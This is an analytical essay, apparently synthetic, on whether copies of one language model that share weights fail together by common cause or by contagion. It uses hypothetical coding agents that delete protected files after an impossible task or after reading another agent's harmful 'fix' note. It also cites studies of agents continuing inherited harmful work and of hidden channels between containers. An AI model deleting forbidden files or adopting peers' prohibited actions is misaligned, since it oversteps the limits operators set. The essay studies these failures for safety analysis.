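# Shared model weights as a common susceptibility behind both contagion and common-cause failure

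## What copies of one model share, and two ways they come to fail together

A company that deploys a large language model runs many copies of it at once. The copies all use the same learned numbers, called weights, but each has its own session with its own user or task. Sometimes several copies commit similar harmful acts closer together than chance would explain. An investigator who finds such a cluster has two kinds of explanation to consider: some outside condition may have acted on each copy separately (common cause), or one copy's output may have made another act as it otherwise would not have (contagion).

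Epidemiologists sort outbreaks in much the same way. Columbia University's glossary *types of epidemic* distinguishes point-source epidemics, in which everyone catches the disease at the same time, usually from a single exposure, from propagated epidemics, in which it passes from person to person. Public-health training material on OppiaMobile also describes epidemics that start from a common source and then spread between people. Unlike human patients, copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that govern how they respond. If identical weights make the copies respond alike to a shared condition, they may also make the copies readily adopt each other's outputs. In that case, it isn't obvious that a failure can be classed as only contagion or only common cause.

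### Weights, instances and chance

Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes weights as the numerical parameters that set how strongly the artificial neurons in a network connect to one another. Training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors, and a finished model amounts to one particular setting of billions of these values. In ordinary use, a session changes the text the model works on but not the weights.

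An instance, or copy, is one running session. Its context is all the text available to the model at that moment: the instructions, the request, and whatever the session has produced so far. The model uses the context and its weights to compute P(next token | context, weights), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the context and the calculation repeats. All instances have the same weights, but their contexts and random draws differ.

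Most of the worrying cases involve agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines these in its glossary as systems that carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on their environment with little or no human oversight. An agent's context fills with file listings, error messages, web pages and sometimes text that another agent wrote.

Two copies with identical contexts can behave differently even when the operator switches the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model was given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8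 in "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which handles requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sum. With code that keeps the order the same whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. Other people's traffic can therefore change an instance's output, but this is best treated as one more source of chance, not as contagion in the sense meant here, because no content passes between sessions.

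In agents these small differences grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of real software problems, and found that runs of the same model on the same problem typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. One pair of runs at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one run searched for a piece of code in a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. One agent solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so on more than a third of the problems, some of five copies with the same weights and instructions would succeed and others would fail.

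Copies of one model can get very different results on the same task, or all get the same result. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Three runs are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that weights set the probability of an act in a given context, and that this probability can be anywhere from even odds to near certainty. Shared weights alone therefore don't explain why several copies did the same thing.

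### One afternoon, told three ways

Suppose a software company runs forty coding agents, all instances of one model. On ordinary work, an agent deletes a protected file about once in a thousand tasks. If each agent does one task an afternoon, the company should expect about one deletion every twenty-five afternoons. But one afternoon, twelve of the forty agents each delete a protected file.

In the common-cause version of the afternoon, a scheduling script sent all forty agents the same faulty task at noon. They had to shrink a project folder below a size limit that none of them could meet without deleting protected files. No agent read anything another had written. Each tried the permitted methods until none were left, and twelve then deleted protected files. The faulty task is the trigger, an outside condition that reaches many instances and makes them more likely to commit the act. All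 twelve agents are seeds, meaning instances that start the act without input from another instance that has already done so.

The same twelve deletions could have happened another way. Suppose the forty agents had different tasks, all feasible. One agent's build failed, so it deleted the protected files, got the build to pass, and posted the deletion in a shared log as a "fix". Twenty others consulted the log when their own builds failed, and eleven of them did what the note recommended. The log is the channel, meaning any path by which one instance's output enters another's context. The first agent is the seed, and the eleven are followers, meaning instances that take up the act after such input.

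Agents can be connected through channels that nobody built for communication. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, audited public set-ups for testing agents and found that one popular tool puts its containers (supposedly separate software environments) on the same default network. The researchers wrote three fresh markers in one container and read all three from another. Switching off the receiver's network blocked the path. They had supplied the address themselves and no model took part, so the test shows that the path exists but not whether an agent would find it. Agents with no direct relationship can also be connected through a public registry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a tool to one, where other agents discover the tool and run it.

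Common-cause failure and contagion can occur in the same incident. Suppose all forty agents received the faulty task, which set a limit they could not meet by any permitted means. Three deleted files without having read anything from the others, and one of those three posted the note, which described this forbidden solution. Eighteen more agents stuck at the same limit read the note, and nine of them deleted their files. Both the task and the note contributed to those nine deletions.

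The list of deleted files is identical in all three histories, but the agents' susceptibility differs. Susceptibility, written s(t, m), is the chance that an instance commits the act given a trigger t and the messages m in its context.

| History | Seeds | Followers | Chance of deletion without the note | Chance after reading the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 12 | 0 | 12 in 40, given the faulty task | no note exists |
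| Contagion | 1 | 11 | about 1 in 1,000, on ordinary work | 11 in 20, on ordinary work |
| Both | 3 | 9 | about 1 in 10, given the faulty task | 9 in 18, given the faulty task |

Wu and colleagues observed a pattern close to the one in the contagion row, where agents almost never start the act but take it up half the time. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks, and in 40–95% of cases when the researchers placed an unfinished harmful piece of work in the context and told the agent to continue. These results make the pattern believable, but they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong unaided or what they would do with messages that arise naturally, because the researchers had a modified model write the unfinished work and ran only twenty scenarios, once each per condition.

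The timing of cases can help show whether a disease spread from person to person or came from a common source. In a point-source outbreak, according to the CDC, the US public health agency, cases climb quickly to a peak and fall off gradually, most of them within one incubation period. Timing is less useful for explaining the deletions because agents have no fixed incubation period. The effects of one faulty task could appear over a whole afternoon if forty runs differed in length, and a widely read note could set off ten deletions within a minute. Wu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with reports of real agents that had converged on one message board. A hidden path between sessions would explain the convergence, but so would common task inputs or independent discovery, and the convergence alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

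### Counterfactuals and the causal graph

In the mixed history, some of the nine followers would probably have deleted their files anyway. With a one-in-ten chance each, about two of the eighteen readers would have done so even if the log had contained no note. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

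A claim of contagion is always counterfactual. Suppose agent 7 read the note and then deleted its files. The session record shows that order of events, which makes agent 7 a follower. To call it contagion, an investigator must also claim that without the note agent 7 would have left the files alone, or would at least have been less likely to delete them. The weaker claim allows for sampling, which can change the outcome from one run to the next. One rerun without the note therefore proves little, since the outcome might have changed by luck. An agent's context, unlike a patient's condition, can be restored to the moment before exposure, so a better check is to run the session from that point a hundred times with the note and a hundred times without it, then compare the rates of deletion.

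In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the model, the starting state, the tools, the harmful objective and its target the same, and changed only whether the agent received the objective as a direct request or as work already under way. The rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points higher when the agent inherited the work. Because everything else stayed fixed, the difference comes from how the agent received the objective.

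A causal graph shows many such claims in one drawing. Each factor is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if changing X, with everything else fixed, would change Y or its chance of happening. In a graph of the file deletions, the common cause appears as arrows running down from the faulty task to each agent's deletion. Contagion appears as a sideways path from agent 1's deletion to the note in the log, and from the note to agent 7's deletion. The mixed history needs both the downward arrows and the sideways path. If the graph has only the downward arrows, erasing the note would have saved no files, and if it has only the sideways path, correcting the task would have saved none.

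The weights belong in the drawing too, with an arrow to every deletion and another to the note, because they also affect whether an agent that has deleted files writes about it afterwards. Their role differs from the task's. The same weights were in use the day before, when nothing happened, but they determine how strongly the agents respond to the task and the note. With other weights, the faulty task might have produced forty reports that the limit was impossible, and the twenty readers of the log might have ignored the note. We can loosely picture the weights as affecting every arrow, but one link on the sideways path is an exception, because whether other agents can read the log depends on how the operator set it up.

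### The thesis, and why the arrows matter

The thesis to be tested is that shared weights explain both common-cause failure and contagion. If s is susceptibility, a common cause needs s(faulty task, no note) to be well above s(ordinary task, no note), while contagion needs s(t, note) to be above s(t, no note) for whichever task t the reader has. Forty copies of one model share a single function s, and both conditions are properties of that function. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that homogeneous agents can respond in step to common information and can pass shared errors through a network. Researchers who study human friendship face a related problem, since friends tend to be alike to begin with (homophily) and that similarity can be mistaken for influence.

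Some experimental evidence links shared weights to shared failure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. The preprint presents this result as evidence of shared blind spots, which would be a common cause. But the second agent works from what the first hands it, so the 90.0% could also include errors that passed from one to the other.

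There are two reasons to doubt the thesis. First, one of the two inequalities could hold without the other, since a developer might train a model that ignores suggestions from other agents but still deletes files when given an impossible task. Second, identical weights may not be necessary for either contagion or common-cause failure. OpenAI had launched agents that ran several different models before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

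An investigator needs to know which arrow caused the failure because the remedies differ. If it was the faulty task, the company must correct the scheduling script, and locking the log would achieve nothing. If it was the note, the company must remove it and restrict the log, or agents that start tomorrow on sound tasks may read it too. A trigger affects only the agents it reaches, whereas a note can affect more agents for as long as it stays up. Retraining the model might weaken both arrows, but it would take a long time and change the model's behaviour on unrelated work. The answer also affects how the company should test the next model. A test that runs one copy alone on an impossible task measures s(faulty task, no note), and a model could pass it and still follow a bad note in the log.

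## Working out what the shared weights contribute

Invented numbers can show how much the weights add to each kind of failure. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 instances, and each receives a faulty task like the one in the file-deletion example. One model in ten is susceptible. Instances of a susceptible model commit the harmful act with the probabilities in this table, and instances of other models never commit it.

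| | No message | Message from a copy that acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Faulty task | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Whenever an instance acts, it also writes a message, and two other instances read it.

The operator can fill the fleet with 1,000 copies of one model chosen at random, or with 100 copies each of ten models, exactly one of which is susceptible. Under both plans, any given instance has a one-in-ten chance of being susceptible, so the plans look equally risky when instances are considered one at a time.

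### Without messages, the same average and a wider range

Suppose first that no instance can read another's messages. The single-model fleet produces an average of 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 harmful acts if the operator chose a susceptible model, which happens one time in ten, and none if the operator chose a safe one. The average over many such fleets is therefore 2. The mixed fleet has 100 susceptible instances, so it also averages 100 × 0.02 = 2 harmful acts.

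The fleets differ in how much their outcomes vary. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is about 6.2 acts for the single-model fleet and 1.4 for the mixed one. About one in ten single-model fleets has a cluster of ten or more acts, compared with fewer than one in ten thousand mixed fleets.

Without a channel between instances, shared weights leave the average number of failures unchanged but concentrate them in one fleet instead of spreading them over ten. That matters a great deal if twenty deletions in one afternoon do more damage than two on each of ten afternoons, as they may if they exhaust the backups. An investigator used to seeing about two acts per faulty task may also take twenty as a sign that something spread, although in this version no instance has read anything from another.

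### With messages, a higher average

With the channel open, each message has two readers. In a fleet that runs only a susceptible model, each reader follows the message with probability 0.40, so the reproduction number, the average number of followers that one acting instance directly produces, is 2 × 0.40 = 0.8. The 20 seeds produce 16 followers, those 16 produce about 13 more, and so on, for a total of 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100 acting instances, including the seeds.

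In the mixed fleet, only one reader in ten is susceptible, so the reproduction number falls to 2 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.08. The 2 seeds rarely lead to further cases, and the total comes to 2 / (1 − 0.08), or about 2.2.

| | One model, 1,000 copies | Ten models, 100 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Average acts without messages | 2 (a one-in-ten chance of 20) | 2 |
| Reproduction number | 0.8 if the model is susceptible, otherwise 0 | 0.08 |
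| Average acts with messages | 10 (a one-in-ten chance of 100) | about 2.2 |

The averages differ because the share of susceptible instances, f, affects both the number of seeds and the reproduction number. The fleet has 20f seeds and a reproduction number of 0.8f, so the expected total is 20f / (1 − 0.8f). Raising f from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the seeds by 10 but the total by 46. A one-in-ten chance that the whole fleet is susceptible therefore gives a higher expected total than a fleet that is certain to be one-tenth susceptible.

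The faulty task here not only starts the chain but also helps it spread, because it makes readers eight times as likely to follow a copy's message. On ordinary work, a message would succeed only one time in twenty, and the reproduction number would be 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Even the part of the cluster that spread by contagion therefore depends on the faulty task.

Wu and colleagues use the same formula in their epidemic model of agents. For a fleet of one model, they multiply the chance that a receiving session adopts the harmful behaviour by the average number of sessions an affected session passes its state to before it recovers or someone isolates it. In the example, these factors are 0.40 and 2. They caution that operators have to estimate the reproduction number from the actual deployment rather than from a test of a single handover, because it also depends on who contacts whom and how quickly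 affected sessions recover.

The total of 100 comes from a branching process, an approximation that assumes every message reaches readers who haven't yet acted. In a real fleet, some readers will already have acted. If each instance can act only once, and each message it reads gives it a separate 0.40 chance of acting, the susceptible fleet averages about 83 acts instead of 100, while the mixed fleet stays at about 2.2. The 100 is also an average, with a standard deviation of about 40, because some chains die out early and others run long by chance.

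The approximation fails once the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose three instances read each message instead of two. In the susceptible fleet, the reproduction number becomes 1.2, and the waves grow, limited only by the size of the fleet. The version of the calculation that accounts for instances being used up gives about 375 acts. In the mixed fleet, the reproduction number rises to 0.12 and the average number of acts only to 2.3. A small change in how widely agents read each other's notes can therefore have a large effect in the susceptible fleet and very little in the mixed one.

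### Who reads whose messages

The mixed fleet's low reproduction number depends on the assumption that readers are a random sample of the whole fleet. Measles research shows what can happen when a similar assumption fails. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* (Truelove, Graham and colleagues, 2019) starts with the same scaling. If one case would infect 15 people in a population with no immunity, and vaccination protects 95% of people, the reproduction number should be 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, too low to sustain an outbreak. But unvaccinated people often live near one another. In simulations with strong clustering and the same 95% coverage, the reproduction number rose to 1.24, and the chance that one imported case would infect at least 5% of the susceptible people rose from zero to 23%.

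A mixed fleet could have the same weakness if each of ten teams in a company runs its own model and keeps its own log. Every message from a susceptible instance then reaches two copies of the same susceptible model, and the reproduction number among them is back at 0.8. The 2 seeds lead to 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 acts, so mixing models removes the one-in-ten chance of 100 acts but leaves the average the same as in the single-model fleet. An audit that counts the models a company uses without checking which ones read each other's output would miss this.

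The example also assumes that nine models in ten are completely safe. If models from different developers have the same weakness, perhaps because they learned from similar text, then ten models give less protection than ten with unrelated weaknesses would.

### Shared susceptibility and the match effect

People often confuse two claims about copies of a model. One is that the copies are all susceptible at once, because they have the same weights and therefore the same s(t, m). The other is that a copy influences another copy more than a model with different weights would. This extra influence, the match effect, might arise because a copy finds a message more convincing when its style or reasoning is what the copy would have produced itself.

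The calculation for the two fleets depends only on shared susceptibility. If the 0.40 were the same whether a copy, another company's model or a human wrote the message, the single-model fleet would still average 10 acts against the mixed fleet's 2.2. A match effect wouldn't change the comparison either, because only one model in the mixed fleet ever acts, so any message about the act that reaches a susceptible instance comes from a copy of that instance.

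A match effect matters when several models are susceptible. Consider the same example with all ten models susceptible and the probabilities unchanged. If readers respond equally to every sender, both fleets have 20 seeds, a reproduction number of 0.8 and an average of 100 acts, so sharing weights makes no difference. If readers instead follow a copy's message with probability 0.40 but a stranger's with probability 0.20, the single-model fleet still averages 100 acts. In the mixed fleet, only a tenth of readers are copies of the sender, so the reproduction number drops to 2 × (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.44 and the average falls to about 36. The match effect accounts for the entire difference between the fleets.

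The general version of Wu and colleagues' model could represent a match effect, because it gives each pair of sending and receiving models its own chance of adoption. The effect would appear as higher chances when the sender and receiver are the same model. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this, which would require varying the sender. In their experiment, the same modified model wrote every harmful fragment.

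An operator could have a different model rewrite every message before delivery. If copies follow each other only because they are all susceptible, this would achieve little unless the rewrite also removed the harmful suggestion. If there is a strong match effect, rewriting the style alone might help.

### Coupling factors and cascades in engineering

Engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A nuclear plant installs several pumps for the same job so that the reactor still gets cooling if one fails, but this helps little if all the pumps fail together. Nuclear-safety analysts look for a root cause and a coupling factor behind such a common-cause failure. The root cause is the reason a component fails, such as contaminated oil. The coupling factor is the condition that exposes several components to that cause, such as a maintenance crew that fills every pump from the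 same drum.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has its analysts identify groups of components with a high potential for common-cause failure. Its guidance document, NUREG/CR-5485, defines these as groups whose members are usually similar in respects such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Copies of a model are about as similar in manufacture as two things can be, but their missions may be unrelated. In the example fleet, the faulty task is the root cause, and the two coupling factors are the shared weights and whatever sent the same task to all 1,000 instances. Because the weights are shared, a task that can make one instance fail can make the rest fail too. Varying either the tasks or the models would break up the cluster of 20.

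The NRC lists the modelling of common-cause groups among the areas that need revised guidance, because uncertainty there can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. An AI operator could make the same error by treating all copies of a model as one group when only a few have permission to delete anything.

A coupling factor of this kind doesn't cover messages between components, so a standard for car electronics is more useful for those. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements "resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause". Cascading failures are also dependent failures, but the word "directly" excludes them, because in a cascade one element fails and then causes another to fail. By this definition, the 20 seeds in the fleet failed from a common cause, and the followers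 failed in a cascade.

ISO notes that a cascading failure can itself be a root cause of a common-cause failure, which blurs the boundary between the two. Agents could easily produce such a case. If one agent posts a harmful "fix" on a page that 500 others consult, the post reaches all 500 from one place, much as a faulty task would, but it is also the output of an agent that had already failed. An investigator can label each link in the chain without difficulty, but a single label for the whole cluster would omit either the cascade or the common cause.

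The standard also defines common mode failure, in which elements fail in the same manner, and this suggests another risk of shared weights. ISO's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift by about the same amount, the comparison does not detect the drift. An operator who has one copy of a model review another copy's plans may have a similar problem, since a reviewer with the same weights may well accept the same bad reason for deleting a file.

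### The corn blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight is an example from outside engineering that involved a shared weakness, a shared condition and spread. From the early 1960s, US seed companies widely used corn with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which spared them the cost of removing tassels by hand. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it carries some genes. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, 85 to 90 percent of the 1970 crop had this cytoplasm. When breeders introduced the cytoplasm, nobody knew that it made plants vulnerable to the blight, which remained a minor disease in the United States until 1969.

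Then a new race of the fungus appeared. According to *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, unlike the older and much milder race, it produces a toxin that acts selectively on certain hosts. It spread through Florida and neighbouring states from late February 1970, the wind carried its spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. The United States lost about 15% of its corn.

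A field trial in Wisconsin had isolated the cytoplasm's effect by planting inbred corn lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, according to a plant pathologist's recollection published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. The trial involved a related disease, yellow leaf blight, but an AI investigator would want the same design, which changes one shared trait and holds everything else constant.

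The cytoplasm and the spores both caused the epidemic, since Bauer names three necessary conditions: a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and favourable weather. The cytoplasm resembles the shared weights, and the spores travelling between fields resemble the messages. Warm, damp weather over many fields resembles the faulty task, since it favours the disease everywhere it reaches. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the fungus came from outside the corn, whereas agents write the harmful messages themselves.

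The severity of the epidemic depended heavily on the other conditions. It was much milder in 1971 than in 1970, even though the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and was present earlier, and many growers still planted susceptible seed. Growers had sown somewhat more resistant corn than expected, but Bauer attributes the milder epidemic mostly to cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August.

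Corn also provides a real counterpart to the mixed fleet. For *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, Sumner and Littrell planted plots with blends of susceptible and resistant corn and deliberately infected some of the susceptible plants. Yield losses were directly proportional to the percentage of susceptible plants. They also varied with distance from the infected plants, as they would if the disease spread from plant to plant.

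The proportional losses are harder to reconcile with the fleet calculation, in which cutting the susceptible share from all to half reduces the acts from 100 to about 17. In the corn plots, losses fell only in proportion to the susceptible share. This may be because lost yield is a poor measure of how many plants were infected, or because spores blew in from neighbouring plots, so that a plant's exposure depended little on the blend around it. The corn results support the idea that one shared trait can matter both to a common condition and to spread, but they don't confirm how much an operator would gain by mixing models.

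### Why susceptibility isn't a third explanation

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the account, often found in textbooks, that breeders blundered by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. It treats the one-year epidemic as an unlucky and unusual consequence of a useful technique. Either way, uniformity alone can't explain why the epidemic came in 1970, since the same cytoplasm had already been in wide use for years.

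The same mistake is easy to make with AI. An incident form might list the task, the messages and the model as alternative causes, but the model's susceptibility contributes to failures through both the task and the messages. In the example, it contributes to both the 0.02 that produces the seeds and the 0.40 that produces the followers. With both the faulty task and the channel removed, 1,000 susceptible instances would commit about one harmful act in total. "It was the model" is therefore true whether 20 instances failed separately or one failure started a chain, so it doesn't help anyone choose between correcting the task and closing the log.

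Treating susceptibility as a rival explanation to contagion also leads to bad inferences. Suppose an investigator runs copies alone on the faulty task and finds that 2% of them commit the act. The investigator can't conclude from this that a defect in the model explains the acts without contagion, because the test leaves out how copies respond to messages, which accounts for most of the 100 acts in the example.

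A flaw in the weights can fairly be called a root cause. Engineers use the term for design flaws, ISO allows the root cause of a common-cause failure to be internal to all the elements that fail, and with different weights none of the acts in the fleet would have happened. But whether a failure is common-cause or cascading depends on how it came about, and a flaw present in every copy can lead to both kinds. If the incident form also requires percentages that add up to 100, the investigator will have to take credit away from the task or the messages and give it to the weights, even though most of these acts needed all three.

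## Using the comparison with homophily, and where it misleads

Two friends who behave alike may have influenced each other, or they may have become friends because they were already alike (homophily). Sociologists have long tried to separate these explanations. Copies of a model are far more alike than any two friends, so an investigator studying a cluster of deletions may well borrow the sociologists' methods. Some of these methods work for copies, but the literature's main warning, that similarity can be mistaken for influence, applies to copies only under certain conditions.

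### Why friends act alike without influence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Joey jumps and then his friend Ian does. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or both may be thrill-seekers who became friends through a love of roller coasters. They may also have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was breaking up and jumping was safer than staying. Stopping Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

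Their causal graph gives each person i a lasting hidden trait Xᵢ, such as thrill-seeking, and a behaviour Yᵢ(t) at each time t. The tie Aᵢⱼ equals 1 if i counts j as a friend. Arrows run from Xᵢ to i's behaviour, and from both Xᵢ and Xⱼ to the tie, since similar people befriend each other. Any influence is an arrow from j's earlier behaviour, Yⱼ(t − 1), to i's later behaviour, Yᵢ(t), present only where there is a tie.

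Without that last arrow, nobody influences anybody, but Joey's jump still helps to predict Ian's. It is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker, and because friends tend to share the trait, it is also evidence that Ian is one. The correlation depends on looking only at friends, since Joey's character would be no guide to Ian's if they were random strangers. In a causal graph, the tie is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains that selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes, and studying pairs of friends always involves that selection.

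The order of events doesn't help much. In one of Ogburn's examples, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because injuries have recently ended their running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does months later. An observer who didn't know about the injuries would see Lee apparently following Pat. Adjusting for their starting weights wouldn't fix this, because the injuries affect how their weights change afterwards.

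Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler faced these objections over their well-known studies based on the Framingham Heart Study. They reported that people were 57% more likely to be obese if they had a friend who was, according to VanderWeele and An (2013), in *Social Networks and Causal Inference*. They also found a stronger association when the person had named the friend than when the friend had named the person, and argued that shared surroundings couldn't explain the difference. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on 400 simulated people whose behaviour depended only on their own traits. These people tended to name friends with middling trait values, so those who named friends differed systematically from those they named. The same asymmetry appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs, without any influence between friends.

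Researchers could separate influence from homophily if they measured every part of the trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects who befriends whom. Otherwise they need strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships, and Shalizi and Thomas point out that assuming they are all linear isn't enough. They also sketch a test that ignores the ties. It repeatedly splits the population into random halves and checks whether one half's earlier behaviour predicts the other's later behaviour. They warn that the test may have very little power to detect real influence.

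Influence may still be common. Shalizi writes in his online notebook *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks* that he is equally convinced that social influence happens and that most studies of it provide no information.

### What a flawed analysis can still test

Another critic, Russell Lyons, argued that Christakis and Fowler's statistical models were self-contradictory, because a person's current state was the outcome in one equation and a predictor in another. VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2012), in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests*, replied that such analyses could still test whether there was any contagion, even if they couldn't measure how much. If there is none, the influence term is zero and the contradiction disappears. Using the friend's state from one period further back also removes the problem of statistical dependence between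 people, again if there is no contagion.

VanderWeele and An state that the reply holds only if researchers have already dealt with homophily and shared surroundings. It therefore answers Lyons's statistical complaint but does not solve the problem of the hidden trait. Shalizi (2012), in a *Comment* on the paper, welcomed it as a corrective to Lyons's more extreme statements but thought it "goes too far in some places".

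Christakis and Fowler defended their method in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011) by citing simulations in which people chose friends by a hidden trait and the method still detected influence accurately. The simulations show only that the bias can be small, not that it was small in Framingham.

A more cautious approach is to calculate how much influence must remain after allowing for a given amount of hidden homophily. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, does this for the US House votes on the 2008 bank rescue, when 58 members switched from no to yes within four days. The apparent influence between connected legislators remains after allowing for mild homophily, but not for moderate or strong homophily. A claim of contagion among copies of one model can still be defensible, even though the copies are as alike as they could be,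 because the bias comes from some pairs being more alike than others, and in a one-model fleet all pairs are equally alike.

### Manski's reflection problem

VanderWeele and An list three reasons why people with a social tie may resemble each other: influence, homophily and a shared environment. They consider it essentially impossible to distinguish these with data from a single moment, and connect the difficulty to what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in 1993. As Shalizi and Thomas summarise Manski's result, researchers generally can't detect the effect of a group's average behaviour on its members without strong assumptions.

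Suppose that each agent's chance of deleting files is p = a + b·p̄, where a is the chance due to the task and the model, p̄ is the average rate in the fleet, and b is the strength of the fleet's influence on each member. If all the agents are in the same position, p equals p̄, so p̄ = a / (1 − b). If twelve of forty agents delete files, p̄ is 0.30, which fits both a = 0.30 with no influence and a = 0.15 with b = 0.5. Measuring p̄ more precisely would not help to choose between them.

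### Matching friends with agents

| Among friends | Among agents |
|---|---|
| Hidden trait | Weights |
| Friendship | Shared deployment, or a channel |
| Behaviour | Harmful act |
| Shared environment | Trigger, such as a faulty task |

Friendship both indicates likeness and carries influence. Among models, these correspond to two separate things, shared weights and a channel between models, and an operator can have one without the other. Forty copies in one deployment may have no way to read each other's output, and two unrelated models may share a log. Friends also choose each other, whereas copies are together because the operator chose one model for all of them.

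In Shalizi and Thomas's graph, Ian's own trait and Joey's behaviour both influence whether Ian jumps, and the two causes may reinforce each other. A thrill-seeker may be more likely both to jump alone and to follow a friend. The comparison with shared weights holds in this important respect, since the weights affect how an agent responds both to an impossible task and to a note.

### Why the weights are not a rival explanation

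Researchers who study friendship try to measure how much of the association between friends remains after removing the part due to homophily, so the more homophily explains, the less is left for contagion. With copies of a model, the same susceptible weights can produce both the copies that fail first and the copies that catch the failure from them, so evidence of susceptibility doesn't count against contagion.

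Rerunning the afternoon with a safer model to control for the weights could badly mislead an investigator. If the safer model deleted nothing, it might have resisted the note, the faulty task or both. The rerun would show that the original weights mattered, but not how the deletions happened.

The weights of a one-model fleet also aren't a confounder, because every agent has the same ones. A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which makes them correlate even if one doesn't influence the other. It can only do this if it varies. Thrill-seeking confounds the study of friends because some people have more of it than others, so Joey's jump is a clue to what sort of person Ian is. Agent 1's deletion is no such clue about agent 7 if we already know that both run the same weights. Within the fleet, the weights can't explain why agents that read a note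 behave differently from agents that didn't.

Shared weights are an effect modifier, a factor that changes how strongly a cause acts. In the example fleet, a message raises a susceptible copy's chance of acting on the faulty task from 0.02 to 0.40, while a safe model's chance stays at zero. Comparing copies that read the message with copies that didn't would correctly measure its effect on the susceptible model, provided nothing else differed between the two groups, but the result wouldn't apply to other models.

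VanderWeele and An discuss studies of college roommates whom universities paired at random. Random pairing removes homophily because the roommates didn't choose each other, but both may still get poor marks because they live on a noisy street. Similarly, copies in a one-model fleet share the same weights but often differ in which triggers they encounter, so two copies may both fail because they encountered the same trigger.

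Suppose that twenty of the forty agents get the faulty task, twenty get ordinary tasks, and the note in the log has no effect on anyone. Agents that get stuck tend to consult the log, so sixteen of the agents with the faulty task read the note, compared with four of the others. Each agent with the faulty task has a 30% chance of deleting files, and the others delete nothing. The expected deletion rate is 24% among readers and 6% among non-readers. This fourfold difference comes entirely from the task, which affects both who reads the log and who deletes files. Among agents with the faulty task, the expected rate is 30% for readers and non-readers alike.

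If all forty agents had received the same faulty task, the task couldn't confound the comparison either, but other parts of their contexts might. For example, an agent that had already tried every permitted method would be more likely both to open the log and to delete files.

The roommate studies suggest a partial remedy. VanderWeele and An describe work in which Kremer and Levy used students' drinking in the year before college to predict how much their randomly assigned roommates drank. The shared room could not have affected the earlier drinking. For agents, the counterpart would be a note written before the faulty task went out and shown only to some agents, chosen at random.

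Shared weights don't confound comparisons inside the fleet, but they limit what anyone can learn from it about other models. Ogburn distinguishes confounding from statistical dependence, which arises whenever a hidden trait affects two or more people's outcomes. Dependence lowers the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. In the example fleet, where one model in ten is susceptible, 1,000 copies of one randomly chosen model provide about as much information about models in general as 53 instances that each run a separately chosen model. An operator could therefore measure the effect of a note precisely in such a fleet and still know little about how often models in general commit the act.

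### When the weights do confound

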